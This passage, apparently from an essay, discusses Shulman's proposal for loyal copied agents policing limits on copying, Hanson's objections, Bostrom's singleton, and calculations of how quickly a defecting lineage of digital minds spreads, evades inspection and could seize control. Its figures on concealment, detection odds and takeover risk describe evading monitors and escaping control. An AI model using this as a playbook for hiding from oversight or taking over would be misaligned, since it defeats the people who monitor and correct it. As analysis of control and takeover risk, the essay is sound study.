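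Shulman suggests that police of this kind could also help rival countries trust each other. Suppose two governments agree to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will admit the other's inspectors for fear of spying. They could send joint teams that include copies loyal to each side. The teams would run inside a program whose code both governments can read, and could send only short, public messages. Inspectors would regularly be reset to saved states so that they forget what they had seen, but any member could still report a violation.

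The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that teams and firms often share values but nations rarely do, and thinks shared values become harder to maintain as a group grows. To Hanson, Shulman seems to assume that a mind keeps its values in something like a small file, easy to copy and compare. If values are mixed with everything else the mind has learned, finding and removing differences could be difficult. Constantly replacing workers with copies of one saved mind would also discard what they had learned on different jobs. A mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

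Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared loyalty. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer pay for its computer. This is a reasonable reply on productivity, but contracts would not stop selection, because emulations that earn more would still make more copies and those that earn less would disappear.

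Resetting police agents to the same saved state also keeps them from learning the tricks that rule-breakers develop. Developers could update the saved state, but each update could change the agents' loyalties, and every copy would then share the flaw. Identical copies would also all miss the same kind of evidence.

### How long the police have to act

Suppose nearly every agent obeys a limit on copying, and a defecting lineage that ignores it gains a 5 per cent advantage in successors per generation. If the defectors start as one agent in a million, their number relative to the others after n generations is

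(1/999,999) × 1.05ⁿ

This reaches one, so that defectors make up half the population, after log(999,999)/log(1.05), or about 283 generations. The time available depends on both the advantage and the length of a generation:

| Defectors' advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | Time if a generation lasts a day | Time if a generation lasts ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 3.8 years | 9.6 days |
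| 5% | 283 | 9 months | 2 days |
| 20% | 76 | 11 weeks | 13 hours |
| 50% | 34 | 5 weeks | 6 hours |

Defection is nearly invisible for most of this time. With a 5 per cent advantage, defectors make up only 1 per cent of the population after 189 generations, but they reach half after another 94.

If the police inspected 1,000 random agents every generation and always recognised a defector, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within about 103 generations, by which time defectors would make up about 0.015 per cent of the population. If they recognised only one in a hundred of the defectors they inspected, reaching the same chance would take about 197 generations, and defectors would then make up about 1.5 per cent. Better concealment would therefore roughly double the time to discovery, but let the lineage grow about a hundred times as large first.

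After the police find one defector, they still have to remove the rest. They stop the lineage from spreading if they delete about 4.8 per cent of its copies each generation. In a population of a billion, 0.015 per cent is 150,000 defectors. Removing them all would take about 210 generations if the police deleted 10 per cent each generation, and about 19 if they deleted half. A slow campaign would also favour the defectors that hide best, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

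Many defectors' lineages die out by chance in the first few generations, before anyone notices them. Yudkowsky gives the rule that a new variant's probability of spreading through a population is roughly twice its advantage, so a single defector with a 5 per cent advantage has about a 10 per cent chance. These early losses protect the population only if defections are rare. After seven independent defections with that advantage, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one lineage has established itself.

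The estimate of 283 generations also depends on the defectors doing nothing except reproducing. If they interfered with inspections or took over the police's own computers, the police might lose control long before defectors reached half the population. If the defectors redesigned themselves, their advantage would not stay at 5 per cent.

### A single power

Policing benefits everyone, including those who do not contribute. Yudkowsky notes that a gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not become more common, because it would help every genotype equally. Similarly, if some agents spend 1 per cent of their resources on policing and others spend nothing, the ratio of police to other agents will halve about every 69 generations, even if the policing works. To prevent this, agents would have to make everyone contribute, which itself requires enforcement.

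Neighbouring groups create the same problem. Suppose one country polices all its agents, which makes it grow 2 per cent more slowly than a neighbour that doesn't police its own. Even if the unpoliced country started with a millionth of all agents, it would have half of them after about 680 generations. The policing country can prevent this only if it persuades or forces its neighbour to adopt the same rules.

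The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued on these grounds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, under some conditions, only global coordination could protect what people value. He worried that intelligent life might continue to grow more complex while losing the qualities that make it worthwhile. Consciousness, humour and leisure may survive today because they are useful, or because competition is too weak to remove them. If agents that lack these qualities work more cheaply, unrestrained competition could eliminate them. Bostrom proposed changing which designs reproduce most successfully, for instance by taxing some and subsidising others. He called a power able to do this across the whole world a singleton, which could be a democratic world government or an enforceable treaty as well as a dictatorship.

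Shulman's police would make such a power easier to create, and he recognises that this includes bad ones. Loyal copies could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state with one officer for each resident. They could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would probably not attack, but a superorganism might, because it could replace the members it lost.

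A singleton can choose what to select for, but it might choose badly, and no outside competitor could correct the mistake. Ten companies that share a flawed benchmark have the same problem on a smaller scale. Brennan and colleagues' rule-followers die out if the rule they can never break turns out to be wrong. A singleton that removed their rivals would let them survive whether or not the rule was wrong.

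Even a good singleton would have to keep its own members from changing. Suppose the chance that a defecting lineage escapes control and takes over is one in 10,000 per generation. The chance of avoiding this is 99 per cent over 100 generations but only 37 per cent over 10,000. With one generation a day, the chance of a takeover would pass 50 per cent after 19 years. The singleton could reduce the risk by slowing reproduction or by improving its policing faster than defectors improve their methods.

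Shulman thinks agents would have to establish such a power before they spread into space. Sending a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun and getting a reply takes more than eight years. A defecting lineage with daily generations and a 5 per cent advantage could take over a colony there in about nine months, so the colony would have to police itself.
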